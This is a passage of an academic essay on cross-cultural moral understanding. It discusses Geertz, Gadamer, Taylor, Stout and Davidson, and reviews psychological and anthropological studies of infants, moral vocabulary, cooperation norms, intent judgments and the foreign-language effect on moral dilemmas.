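Bronislaw Malinowski did fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. His books made him the model of an anthropologist who lives among his hosts until he sees the world as they do. After his death, his widow published his private diary, which caused a scandal because he had written rudely about the islanders and had spent much of his time wishing he were somewhere else. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, recalls that most people argued about Malinowski's character. Geertz was more interested in the fact that Malinowski had evidently understood the islanders anyway, and he concluded that understanding them cannot depend on closeness of feeling.

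The diary is weaker evidence than this suggests. People often understand their relatives' feelings well even when exasperated with them. Malinowski's case shows that an ethnographer can work without much affection for his hosts, but Malinowski may still have used the kind of imagination Berlin describes.

Geertz's better argument is that empathy tends to import the learner's own ideas. Westerners usually think of a person as a self-contained centre of feeling and decision, distinct from other people and from society. Geertz considers this idea rather peculiar among the world's cultures. A Westerner who asks how she would feel in a Balinese man's place will probably imagine a self like her own in his circumstances.

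### Stage fright in Bali

Geertz's alternative uses a distinction from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people apply to themselves and their neighbours without effort, such as love. An experience-distant concept is one that specialists use for their own purposes, such as "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment in someone or something. An anthropologist who used only experience-near concepts would write about witchcraft as a witch would, and one who used only experience-distant concepts would write about it as a geometer would. Geertz recommends going back and forth between the two, which he calls tacking.

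In Bali, Geertz began with the systems of names and titles that people use to place a person among others. The Balinese have at least half a dozen, and the simplest goes by birth order. It has four names and then starts again, so a fifth child is another "first-born". Stillborn children count too. A living "second-born" may therefore be older than his "first-born" brother, and the names are a poor guide to who is older. Geertz suggests that they make sense if the Balinese see a person as the temporary holder of a part in a play that never ends.

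This general idea helped Geertz interpret *lek*, a word translators usually render as "shame". He thinks it is closer to stage fright, the fear that someone will botch his public part and that the individual behind it will show through. A man who had secretly done something disgraceful might feel shame but not stage fright, while a man who fumbled an honoured guest's title might feel stage fright though he had done nothing wrong. A learner could therefore find out which translation is better by noticing when people speak of *lek*.

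Geertz uses Balinese names as evidence for the idea of life as theatre, then uses that idea to explain the names and *lek*. He compares this to baseball, since nobody can know what a catcher's mitt is without knowing what baseball is. But a mistaken general idea could distort every detail that seems to confirm it, and he says little about how he would detect the mistake. His Balinese hosts could correct him, but he also says that people hardly notice the concepts they use every day, so they would probably be better at telling him that he had misused *lek* than at assessing his theory of the Balinese self.

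### Gadamer's fusion of horizons

The German philosopher Gadamer wrote *Truth and Method* (1960) mainly about how readers understand the texts of their own tradition. In *Gadamer on the Human Sciences*, Taylor (2002) extends Gadamer's account to societies that do not share the reader's tradition. Gadamer uses the word "horizon" for what a person can make sense of, given assumptions so familiar that she does not know she is making them. A literal horizon is everything she can see from where she stands, and it moves as she does.

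Taylor's example is the assumption that people hold personal opinions. In modern Western societies, everyone is supposed to have one about religion, and a historian may write about the religious opinions of people in another age without noticing the assumption. But those people may have had no concept of a personal opinion, and may have regarded someone who thought for himself about the gods as a rebel or a heretic. When the historian realises this, she sees that holding beliefs as personal opinions is a peculiarity of her own society, and she sees the other people's beliefs without that distortion. Taylor thinks she could not have done either without the other.

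Gadamer calls the result a fusion of horizons. The historian can now describe several ways of holding a belief, of which personal opinion is one. Her expanded language also goes beyond that of the people she studies, since they had no notion of a personal opinion about the gods.

She could not have cleared away all her assumptions before she started, because she would have understood nothing without some sense of what a human life is like. She has to discover them one at a time, when something in the other people's lives does not fit them. Taylor adds that discovering them changes how she understands herself, which is why people often resist it. Conquerors in particular have liked to believe that they already had all the words they needed to describe other people.

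If this is right, the best account of a people depends partly on who is studying them. Taylor expects historians in twenty-fifth-century China to write about the Roman Empire differently from historians in twenty-second-century Brazil, because different things about the Romans will puzzle them. He denies that this is relativism, because no statement will be true in China and false in Brazil, and each group can still produce better and worse histories. He also thinks an account improves when it makes more points of view intelligible to one another, as when the Chinese historians consider Gibbon's point of view as well as the Romans'.

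Geertz could explain *lek* to his audience because they knew about actors and stage fright. Someone from a society without theatres would need another comparison, perhaps with a priest who forgets the words of a rite. Both might come to understand *lek* well from different starting points in their own lives, which suggests that learners may not need a universal one.

### A vocabulary that belongs to neither side

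Taylor had described the goal of this process in *Understanding and Ethnocentricity*, a lecture he gave in Delhi in 1981. He argued that a theory about another society does not have to use either that society's language or ours. He called the alternative "a language of perspicuous contrast" (quoted in Rothfork, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2*), which presents both ways of life as possible answers to something constant in human life.

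One of Taylor's examples is a tribe that dances during a drought. James Frazer, the Victorian anthropologist, treated such magic as mistaken technology. Others say that the dancers are expressing what rain means to them. Taylor suggests that both interpretations separate controlling the world from expressing an attitude to it, a distinction the dancers may not have made. His view also fits the Zande crop rites better than Winch's account does. A Zande farmer can say that his medicines make things grow without separating that from what the rite means to him.

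The learner still has to decide what to compare with what. When the Spanish conquerors of Mexico saw Aztec priests cutting out human hearts, they concluded that the Aztecs worshipped the Devil. Taylor thinks they were at least right that the sacrifices corresponded to the Church and the Mass in Spain. A modern social scientist explained the sacrifices by a shortage of protein, which would make the slaughterhouse the right comparison. Taylor thinks this leads nowhere, and a need for protein does not seem to explain why the Aztecs built pyramids. But he gives no rule for finding the right comparison. He also warns that any name for what the Mass and the sacrifices have in common is risky. "Religion" is the obvious choice, but a Spaniard who used it would bring in everything he already believed about God and the Devil.

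Scholars of Chinese philosophy have tried something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on comparative philosophy describes how Aaron Stalnaker uses "bridge concepts" to compare the Confucian Xunzi with Augustine. One is "spiritual exercises", or practices meant to transform the self. Stalnaker treats this concept as a cluster of ideas that may work differently in each thinker, so a reader can compare the two without assuming that Xunzi's ritual is a kind of Christian discipline.

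MacIntyre's learner becomes fluent in the other language, without translating, before she compares it with her own. She then has two first languages and no third language. Taylor's learner compares from the beginning and expresses what she has understood in a vocabulary that came out of the comparison. The passages Rothfork quotes still require her to master how the people describe themselves, but she does not have to explain them in their own words.

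The quarrel over the fence in Ireland shows what difference this makes. MacIntyre's bilingual could not state the Irish complaint in the settlers' English without seeming to give up her case, because she had to admit that the field belonged to nobody. Taylor's learner would look for a contrast between land that belongs to nobody because nobody has taken it yet and land that belongs to nobody because nobody may take it. She could then state both positions in the same terms, and the settler could no longer mistake the complaint for a concession. But she could not work out from this contrast whether the Irish would also have objected to a mill on the river. MacIntyre's learner would know that, though she might be unable to explain it to a settler.

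MacIntyre might reply that the new vocabulary is only modern English with a few additions, and so still belongs to the learner's side. That is a real danger, especially when she is writing for people like herself. Taylor's model is a conversation in which equals look for terms that both accept as a fair description of each other. The Irish of 1700 were not in a position to insist on such terms, and the Aztecs whom historians write about cannot object to how they are described. In these cases the learner has to look for the objections herself, and she may easily miss some.

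### How Stout enlarges a moral language

In Stout's account, a learner keeps her own moral language and adds to it. Placher's *After Babel* (1989) says that Stout, in *Ethics after Babel* (1988), denies that there is a universal human language for making or defending ethical judgments. But Stout does not think this confines people to separate moralities. Quirk explains that someone who lacks a moral term can adopt it from people who have it, or consider it and reject it.

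Stout calls this moral bricolage, from the French for making something from whatever is at hand. Andrejč (2021), in *Religiozni moralni jeziki, sekularnost in hermenevtična nepravičnost*, connects it with Wittgenstein's comparison of language to an old city, where people have added houses and streets for centuries without an overall plan. A typical European moral language contains bits of Plato, the Bible, Kant and modern psychology. If moral languages have always grown like this, *li* is a fairly ordinary addition. An English speaker who finishes the *Analects* with a working grasp of *li* can say things in English that she could not say before, at least to other readers of the book.

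Stout, like MacIntyre, thinks untranslatability is temporary. But MacIntyre's model for overcoming it is Aquinas, an exceptionally gifted thinker, whereas Stout thinks every generation does this work.

In the London Review of Books, the Kantian philosopher Alan Donagan's review of Stout's *Ethics after Babel* mentions Stout's example of readers of Mario Puzo's novel *The Godfather*, who learn a new "moral language" from the way its Mafia characters judge one another. Early in the novel, an undertaker asks Don Corleone to avenge his daughter and offers to pay. The Don is insulted, because the man has avoided his friendship for years and now treats him like a hired killer. A reader who already knew the words "friendship" and "respect" is learning what these characters think friendship and respect require.

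Donagan objects that this is not a language, since its words depend on the rest of English for their meaning. He is right, but that dependence also explains why readers learn it so quickly. *The Godfather* is an easy case both for this reason and because Puzo was writing for outsiders and could explain whatever they needed to know.

A language may also adopt a word without most of the idea it expressed. Captain Cook came across "taboo" in Tonga in 1777, and English speakers now use it for subjects that people avoid in polite conversation. They did not adopt the practices that had given the word its use. Quirk's view that understanding depends on shared skills as well as beliefs helps to explain why. Stout's argument gives good reason to think that any particular gap in understanding can be closed, but adding a word to a language does not show that its speakers have closed one.

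### What the learner already has

All these accounts seem to assume that people have something in common. Geertz admits that an anthropologist needs normal capacities for fellow-feeling, though mainly so that people will put up with her and talk to her. One of his examples suggests that she also needs them to understand what she sees. In Java he knew a young man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile, apologised formally for his wife's absence, and tried to flatten his feelings by mystical techniques. He told Geertz that one has to be "smooth inside and out". Geertz says that a Westerner can take the Javanese idea of the self seriously only after seeing something like this. But a visitor with no idea what it is to lose a wife would have noticed only that the man was polite.

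The same is true of his explanation of *lek*. It works only for people who have felt something like stage fright, or can at least imagine being embarrassed in public. It does not require Geertz to feel as the Balinese do, and whether anthropologists can learn to feel an unfamiliar moral emotion is a separate question.

Taylor openly relies on something humans have in common. He contrasts different responses to "human constants", and he says that we can eventually make sense of Aztec sacrifice because it deals with "a human condition we share". He calls this a powerful presupposition that someone could in principle challenge. If we gave it up, he thinks, the Aztecs would be as unintelligible to us as members of another species.

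Learners also need more basic abilities. Geertz had to work out what his hosts were talking about, follow what they did, and notice when they corrected him. Lazurca (2022), in *Modelling Speech and Speakers*, explains that for Gadamer a conversation always involves a subject matter as well as two speakers, so both speakers must be able to attend to the same thing. Stout's reader has to see that the undertaker has made a mistake before she can learn from it. It is hard to imagine anyone learning a morality without these abilities.

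The best answer is that these abilities are too general to count as a capacity for moral understanding. If they amounted to a universal capacity for morality, they would also amount to a universal capacity for baseball, and nobody thinks we need such a capacity to explain how foreigners learn the game.

This answer works well for sharing attention, following a practice and correcting a mistake, but less well for the Javanese widower. An immortal who could do all three might learn when the Javanese smile, but would not understand how hard it was for this man to smile. The immortal lacks the experience of loss, however, not a moral faculty. The objection therefore brings Taylor close to Nussbaum, who also starts from problems that every human life contains. The main difference is that he is warier of naming them in advance. Stout can assume less, since his learner might rely on whatever her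 own morality happens to share with the new one.

### What separates this view from Davidson's

Davidson also denies that understanding needs a special human faculty, and Stout relies on Davidson's argument that no language could be wholly untranslatable. Taylor accepts that argument too, but thinks it addresses a problem nobody really faces, because strangers already understand much of what the other does. He wants to know how they come to understand the rest.

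Taylor thinks the principle of charity leaves out something important for understanding others. It tells an interpreter to make the best sense of people in her own language, but this could mean the language she has when she meets them or the larger one she will have after learning from them. Taylor does not accuse Davidson of recommending the first, but says it makes it very easy to distort what others mean. To reach the larger language, she has to find out which of her assumptions is in the way. Taylor therefore wants to keep some notion of different horizons or schemes, which Davidson rejects.

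Davidson came closer to this view in later work. Lazurca quotes him describing dialogue as a "crucible" in which people melt down and reshape their words. But Lazurca finds that Davidson and Gadamer still disagree about when speakers must agree. For Davidson, a speaker and listener need only give the speaker's words the same meaning by the end of an exchange, and the agreement need not last. Gadamer requires some agreement beforehand, and Lazurca argues that this lets Gadamer's account make sense of larger cultural differences. This prior agreement need not be a foundation that all human beings already share, since Gadamer also says that a conversation creates a common language more than it presupposes one.

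The views differ most clearly in what they try to explain. Davidson asks what any interpreter must share with any speaker, and his answer would hold even if neither of them learned anything new about how to live. Geertz, Gadamer, Taylor and Stout ask how someone comes to understand what she does not yet share. A Spaniard in Mexico in 1520 might have correctly interpreted nearly everything the Aztecs told him about rain, maize and their children. He would have had all the agreement Davidson requires but could still have gone home believing that their priests served the Devil.

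## What people share before and across moral languages

The philosophers discussed so far support their claims about human nature with anecdotes, imaginary peoples and a few real ethnographies. Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have searched more systematically for what people share. Some study infants, who have not yet learned any moral vocabulary, and others compare the vocabularies and moral codes of many societies. The evidence supports some candidates for a universal capacity better than others, and the most famous result has not held up well.

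### Helpers and hinderers

In the best-known experiment, a baby watches a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. Over several rounds, either a second shape pushes the climber up from below or a third pushes it down from above. An experimenter then offers the baby the helper and the hinderer and notes which one the baby reaches for. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom report that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. The preference disappeared when the shapes pushed a lifeless object instead of a climber.

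The three psychologists thought this resembled moral judgment because the babies had nothing to gain. They write, in a passage Goldman quotes in Scientific American, that the evaluations "do not stem from infants' own experiences with the actors involved". Hamlin later went further in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, describing an innate "moral core" that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit how later experience shapes a person's morality. If Hamlin is right, an adult learning *li* would bring this core with her, much as MacIntyre thinks adults still rely on abilities they had before they could talk.

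Others doubted that the babies were evaluating anyone. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested that babies enjoyed the bouncing and reached for whichever shape they associated with it. When the climber bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, most babies chose the hinderer. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin replied that babies have little reason to think the climber wants to reach the top if it doesn't look uphill. In her experiments, babies preferred the helper when the climber kept looking at the top, even if it never bounced.

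Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts to repeat a related study in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes repeating the hill study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

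The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old in 37 laboratories on five continents, and had usable data from 567. The infants chose the helper 49 per cent of the time when there was a climber on the hill, and chose the shape that had pushed the object up 56 per cent of the time when the object was lifeless. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

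This is strong evidence against the preference, at least for the hill show. It is less clear how much it counts against the wider claim, because psychologists have used many other scenes, in which puppets return a dropped ball, comfort someone or share out food. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis, combines 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months and estimates that 64 per cent prefer the kinder character. But studies with larger samples tended to find smaller effects, as would happen if small studies were more likely to be published when they found the preference. The ManyBabies figure is also too low to be due to chance if 64 per cent of children prefer helpers, so either the hill show is a poor way to bring the preference out or the average is too high, and probably both are true.

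Even if the 64 per cent figure were reliable, it would be modest support for a moral core, because about half of the babies would pick the helper if they chose at random.

### Whom babies expect to help whom

The youngest infants in this research were about five days old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed newborns in a Sicilian hospital two looping films side by side. In one, a grey ball pushed another that was struggling up a slope; in the other, it pushed the struggling ball down. The newborns looked at the helping for about 46 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. The difference disappeared when the ball being pushed was inert. Another 18 newborns showed almost the same preference, but the team lost access to the hospital before it could repeat the test with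 the inert ball.

Babies this young have hardly had time to learn what helping looks like. But they may have been responding to something simpler, such as two things moving in the same direction. Geraci and colleagues also leave open whether the preference is moral or only social. The samples are small, and babies can look longer at a film without approving of what happens in it, as people do with car crashes.

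When babies watch one character help another, they may be learning who cares about whom rather than who is good. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, showed infants of 14 and 15 months a yellow character struggling to push a boulder uphill, which one character helped and another hindered. Later a wall blocked the yellow character's path, and one of the other two moved it. The infants looked for 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, so the hinderer's help apparently surprised them. But when a new character needed the wall moved, they looked equally long in both cases. They seemed to expect the helper to keep helping the yellow character, without expecting it to be helpful in general.

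In another of the team's experiments, a character helped A, B and C equally often, but when two of them needed help at once, it chose B over A and C over B. Infants then looked longer if it chose A over C, a pair they had not seen before, so they had apparently worked out whom it cared about most. Each experiment had 52 infants, mostly from American families with a college-educated parent. In a third experiment, infants showed no sign of expecting a helper to favour an old friend over a stranger.

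If this interpretation is right, babies start with a sense of who cares for whom, which is quite different from a sense of who is good or bad. To a student of *li*, a sense of who cares for whom might be at least as useful as a sense of who is good or bad. When Cengzi looks after his body for his parents' sake, the student most needs to notice his relationship with them.

Other recent work suggests that infants do judge character. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, showed children between one and two years old an attack in which someone protected the victim. The children then expected the protector to share fairly between two others. They expected the attacker to share unfairly in the first experiment, which tested 160 children, but had no clear expectation about the attacker in a partial repeat with 96. Pepe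 and colleagues suggest that such results may arise because children assume that anyone who hands out food is a leader or caregiver, and doubt that someone who treats others badly has that role. Their expectation would then still be about relationships.

If infants do form opinions of people, those opinions are easily weakened by inconsistent behavior, which adults meet in almost everyone they have to judge. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants online with a show in which puppets either returned a ball or took it away. The infants looked more at a puppet that always returned the ball than at one that always took it. When a puppet did the opposite one time in five, the preference became doubtful, and it disappeared when the odd act came first.

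*From action to ethics* offers an alternative to a moral core while treating babies as no less social. It argues that care comes before moral knowledge. Babies grow up in relationships with people who look after them, and the paper argues that their concern for others develops gradually from their interest in what those people are doing. This would give all babies a similar start, because they all need care, a shared circumstance of the kind Nussbaum lists, without assuming that they have moral concepts.

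### Putting away the toys

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks humans differ from other apes mainly in what he calls shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal together, with each party aware that both are pursuing it. From around their first birthday, babies follow other people's gaze, point things out and check whether the other person has looked. These abilities are more basic than a preference for helpers, and the evidence for them is better.

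*Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne, Tomasello and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that shows how shared experience could help a learner. A fourteen-month-old and an adult tidy up together by putting toys in a basket. The adult stops and points at a toy still on the floor, and the child usually puts it in the basket. In another version, someone who has not been tidying with the child comes in and points at the same toy in the same way. The child then rarely tidies it away, and may hand it over instead.

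The toy and the gesture are the same in both cases, so the child must be working out what the adult means from what they have been doing together. Davidson's father and daughter could settle on a mug as their topic because both turned towards it. A shared activity, as in the toy experiment, can also settle what the other person wants done about the object. Similarly, if a foreigner is helping to prepare a Confucian ceremony and the host points at the foot of the steps just before the guests arrive, she can guess that he is showing her where to stand rather than drawing her attention to the stonework.

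Warneken, Chen and Tomasello compared children with chimpanzees in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006). An adult played a game or worked on a task with each of them, then suddenly stopped. All the children, who were 18 or 24 months old, tried at least once to get the adult to start again. None of the three chimpanzees did, though they were good at some of the tasks. Three chimpanzees raised by humans are weak evidence about the species. But it does not matter much to a foreigner learning *li* whether chimpanzees can do this, as long as she and her teachers can.

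Liszkowski, Brown and colleagues found in *A Prelinguistic Gestural Universal of Human Communication* (2012) that babies and their carers pointed things out to each other in all seven cultures studied, from Papua New Guinea to Canada. The evidence that pointing and joint activity are universal is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a universal preference for helpers. But these are the abilities that seemed too general to count as a capacity for morality.

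### "Good", "wrong" and "sorry"

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard claim that every language has words for about 65 simple meanings, which they call semantic primes and which include "good" and "bad". In their theory, primes are too simple to define, and speakers can explain all their other words with them. To find the primes in a new language, a linguist looks for words that fit certain basic sentences, such as "this person did something bad" or "something good happened to me".

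"Right" and "wrong" are not on the list. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), Wierzbicka argues that many languages, including some close relatives of English, have no exact equivalents. English speakers use "wrong" for both a cruel act and a mistake in arithmetic, and she thinks this reflects a particular history in which people came to see conduct as a matter of reasoning and evidence. If she is correct, a philosopher who asks whether all peoples agree about right and wrong is using terms that many languages can't translate exactly.

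The method leaves the linguist a lot of discretion. The Greek word *kalos* can mean beautiful, noble or good. A linguist looking for "good" can say that *kalos* has several senses, one of which is exactly the prime, while another could say that it has a single broad meaning that English divides up. If linguists can always separate out the sense they are looking for, it is hard to imagine a language that would prove them wrong. Davidson would expect them to succeed anyway, because he thinks interpretation requires shared values. Linguists have also tested the full list of primes in only a small fraction of the world's languages, which number about seven thousand.

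Every language probably has some way to say that a thing is good. If so, Hare's missionary could count on finding a word for commending things, but not necessarily a specifically moral one.

Wierzbicka and Goddard's theory also implies that a foreign moral word can in principle be translated, though it may take a paragraph of very simple sentences. Such a paragraph about *li* might say that people in some places think it is good to do some things in one way and not in another, because other people then know something about what they feel. This could be accurate, and it avoids the Christian associations of "rites". But someone who had memorised it would still not know why Confucius accepted the silk cap and refused to bow at the top of the steps.

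Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied words for feelings on a much larger scale in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (2019). They compared 2,474 languages from 20 families to find single words that covered two emotions. The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret, and in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. From many such cases, they worked out which emotions the speakers of each language family tend to group together.

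The groupings varied a lot, though they were more similar between language families that were geographically close. In every family, the main divisions were between pleasant and unpleasant feelings and between agitated and calm ones. A newcomer to Bali could use this shared structure to recognize *lek* as unpleasant and agitating, but not to distinguish it from shame, stage fright or fear.

Using one word for two emotions is also weak evidence that people feel them as the same. English speakers say "I'm sorry" when they have broken a vase and when a friend's father has died, but they seldom confuse guilt with sympathy. A linguist who knew only that "sorry" covers both might think they do. Differences in vocabulary may therefore exaggerate how much emotions differ. The structure that the vocabularies share probably reflects human bodies more than anything specifically moral.

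### Cooperation in 60 societies and then 256

Codes of conduct look more alike across societies than words do. According to the theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules solve problems that arise wherever people live together. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested this theory in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) by searching ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. They found 962 moral judgments about such behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

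Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the search to another 196 societies in *Moral universals* (2024), bringing the total to 256. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven kinds of behaviour and had a computer count those words in accounts of the added societies. Again, most of the seven appeared in most societies and in every region. Counting words is cruder than reading the passages, since one that mentions bravery may be about people who think it foolish, but the counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier coding by hand.

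This is the best evidence that moral codes have common content, but it probably overstates the agreement somewhat. Foreign visitors wrote most of the records, and they had to find a people's morality intelligible before they could write about it. One favourable passage is also treated as enough to show that a society values something, even if half its members disagreed.

A more serious limitation is that the seven rules are very general. The Irish and the settlers could both accept the rule about possession and still quarrel over the fence. A newcomer who knew the list would know roughly which topics to ask about, as she would with Nussbaum's spheres, but very little about the answers.

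Common content also doesn't prove that people share a capacity that produces it. Several peoples with no knowledge of one another invented farming, but this doesn't show that humans are born with a faculty for agriculture. They were hungry, they could learn from experience, and seeds grow in much the same way everywhere. Similarly, people who live in groups and have relatives, rivals and limited food may all end up with rules about sharing and theft. Some societies will also have inherited their rules from common ancestors or picked them up from neighbours. The 961 favourable judgments are therefore as consistent with general intelligence and shared circumstances as they are with an innate moral sense.

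### The bag in the market

The distinction between harming someone on purpose and by accident seemed the part of moral judgment most likely to be universal. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016) by telling stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small communities of foragers, herders or farmers. In one story, a man at a busy market takes someone else's bag, either to steal it or because he thinks it is his own. Others were about hitting someone, poisoning a water supply and eating forbidden food.

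People in every society took some account of intentions or excuses, but how much varied greatly. In Los Angeles, people judged a thief far more harshly than someone who had made a mistake, while on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, the distinction made very little difference. It also depended on the kind of offence, so a community might excuse an accident in one case and hardly at all in another.

A later experiment suggests that people on Yasawa are no less able to reason about other people's intentions, but have learned not to give them much weight. Many people in the Pacific consider it presumptuous to speculate about other people's thoughts, and this is the custom on Yasawa. McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (2019), found that Yasawans normally judged an accident that did harm more severely than a failed attempt to do harm. After the researchers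 had prompted them to think about thoughts, they judged the failed attempt more severely.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, reached a similar conclusion in Madagascar. People there say that incest brings disaster even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer for it, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The Malagasy do pay attention to intentions when they discuss other offences, and they understand that an ignorant couple did not mean to do wrong, but an observer who saw only their response to incest might report that they ignore intentions. Astuti and Bloch think the Malagasy are less concerned with blaming the couple than with the more disturbing question of what would become of society if such things could happen.

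*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some things by outcomes alone. A driver in Los Angeles who misread a parking sign still has to pay the fine. A visitor who saw only how the city handles parking fines might wrongly conclude that Californians have no concept of an honest mistake.

Differences in moral judgment therefore do not show that a capacity is missing, any more than common rules show that one is present. A community may have an ability and discourage its members from using it. Surveys that only compare average answers cannot distinguish this from a missing ability. The study of Yasawa could do so only because the researchers changed what people were thinking about and checked whether their judgments changed too.

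A shared tendency may even make an unfamiliar moral tradition harder to learn. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. If all humans share this tendency, it is part of the reason an English reader will find it hard to be as angry about a fence in Ireland in 1700 as a farmer standing next to it was.

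### What would count against each candidate

Evidence can count against a proposed universal capacity by showing that some people lack it or that people can learn a morality without it. The second kind of evidence is rarer, but it bears more directly on whether learning an unfamiliar moral tradition requires that capacity.

The claim that a general ability to learn languages is enough to learn an unfamiliar morality would be doubtful if some people extended ordinary new words correctly but kept misapplying moral ones. People with psychopathic traits are a possible counterexample, since they feel little guilt or pity. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 prisoners and found that those with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at telling moral offences from breaches of convention. This also counts against the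 idea that learners need normal moral feelings. But the prisoners had heard the judgments of this morality all their lives, so they might do much worse with an unfamiliar one.

The ManyBabies result counts against one pre-linguistic capacity, an early and reliable preference for helpers, but it does not bear on shared attention. To challenge the role of shared attention, researchers would have to find a community whose infants do not point, follow a gaze or join in with what others are doing, yet grow up to learn its moral language normally. Babies born blind are a partial test because they cannot follow a gaze. Many learn to talk well, which suggests that people can also share attention through touch and sound.

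Imaginative insight would not be universal if people in some society could not tell an accident from a deliberate act even when a researcher pointed out the difference. Yasawa at first seemed to be such a society, but it was not. The claim that learners *need* insight is easier to challenge. Insight would be helpful but unnecessary if people who are poor at guessing what others feel learned a foreign mourning custom as well as everyone else by asking more questions.

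Hunger and death are likely universal, but the claim that such shared circumstances help people learn an unfamiliar moral tradition could be false. Researchers could test it by teaching people two sets of unfamiliar rules, one that deals with a problem they know from their own lives and one that doesn't, and comparing how well they judge new cases under each. If they did equally well with both, the circumstances Winch and Nussbaum picked out would be universal but would not help people learn.

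Shared standards of reason are the hardest to test fairly, because the tester has to decide what counts as good reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, with appeals to abstract principle at the top. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that people in collectivist societies more often appeal to convention and so score lower, and suggests that the scale is biased towards the West. Confucius's reasoning about the bow at the foot of the steps would also have scored lower. A better counterexample to shared standards would be a community that accepted both a claim and its denial about the same case, for the same purpose, and saw nothing to explain. The Azande do not qualify, because they decline to draw a conclusion they have no use for.

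The remaining possibility is that learners rely only on whatever their own morality happens to share with the new one, and on nothing universal. Unlike the others, this view predicts that a Korean brought up to honour ancestors, a Danish atheist and a Zande farmer will find different parts of *li* difficult, and that each will do best where *li* resembles what they learned at home. If all three made the same mistakes in the same order, the explanation would have to be something they had in common or something about *li* itself. Teaching them an unrelated morality as well would help to separate those two explanations.

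## Whether adults acquire a second moral outlook

An adult may not get very far in learning an unfamiliar morality, whatever she brings to it, and it is an open question whether any adult has learned one as a second first language, in MacIntyre's sense. Psychologists do not seem to have followed a group of adults from their first day in an unfamiliar moral tradition to fluency. But they have compared people's moral judgments in native and foreign languages, and measured how far immigrants come to feel what their new neighbours feel. The anthropologists Jean Briggs and Renato Rosaldo also wrote in unusual detail about what they had failed to learn.

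### The footbridge in a foreign language

A small train is about to kill five people. Someone on a footbridge over the track can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off the bridge, which will kill him. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, put this case to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. Half read it in their native language and half in a language they had learned later. In the native language, 20 per cent said they would push the man, compared with 33 per cent in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18 and 44 per cent.

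The people in the second experiment also read a milder version, in which pulling a switch sends the train onto another track, where it kills one man. About 80 per cent would pull the switch, whichever language they read it in. This makes it unlikely that the foreign text confused people into answering at random, since random answers would have brought the figure closer to 50 per cent.

Psychologists call the choice to save the larger number utilitarian and the refusal to break a rule against killing deontological. They disagree about why using a foreign language would make people more likely to choose the utilitarian option. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language stirs less emotion, so people are less influenced by the horror of pushing someone. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this by asking Chinese students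 to rate how upset, worried and sad each story made them. Students who read in English were less distressed by both stories but judged only the footbridge story differently, and their distress ratings did not explain that difference.

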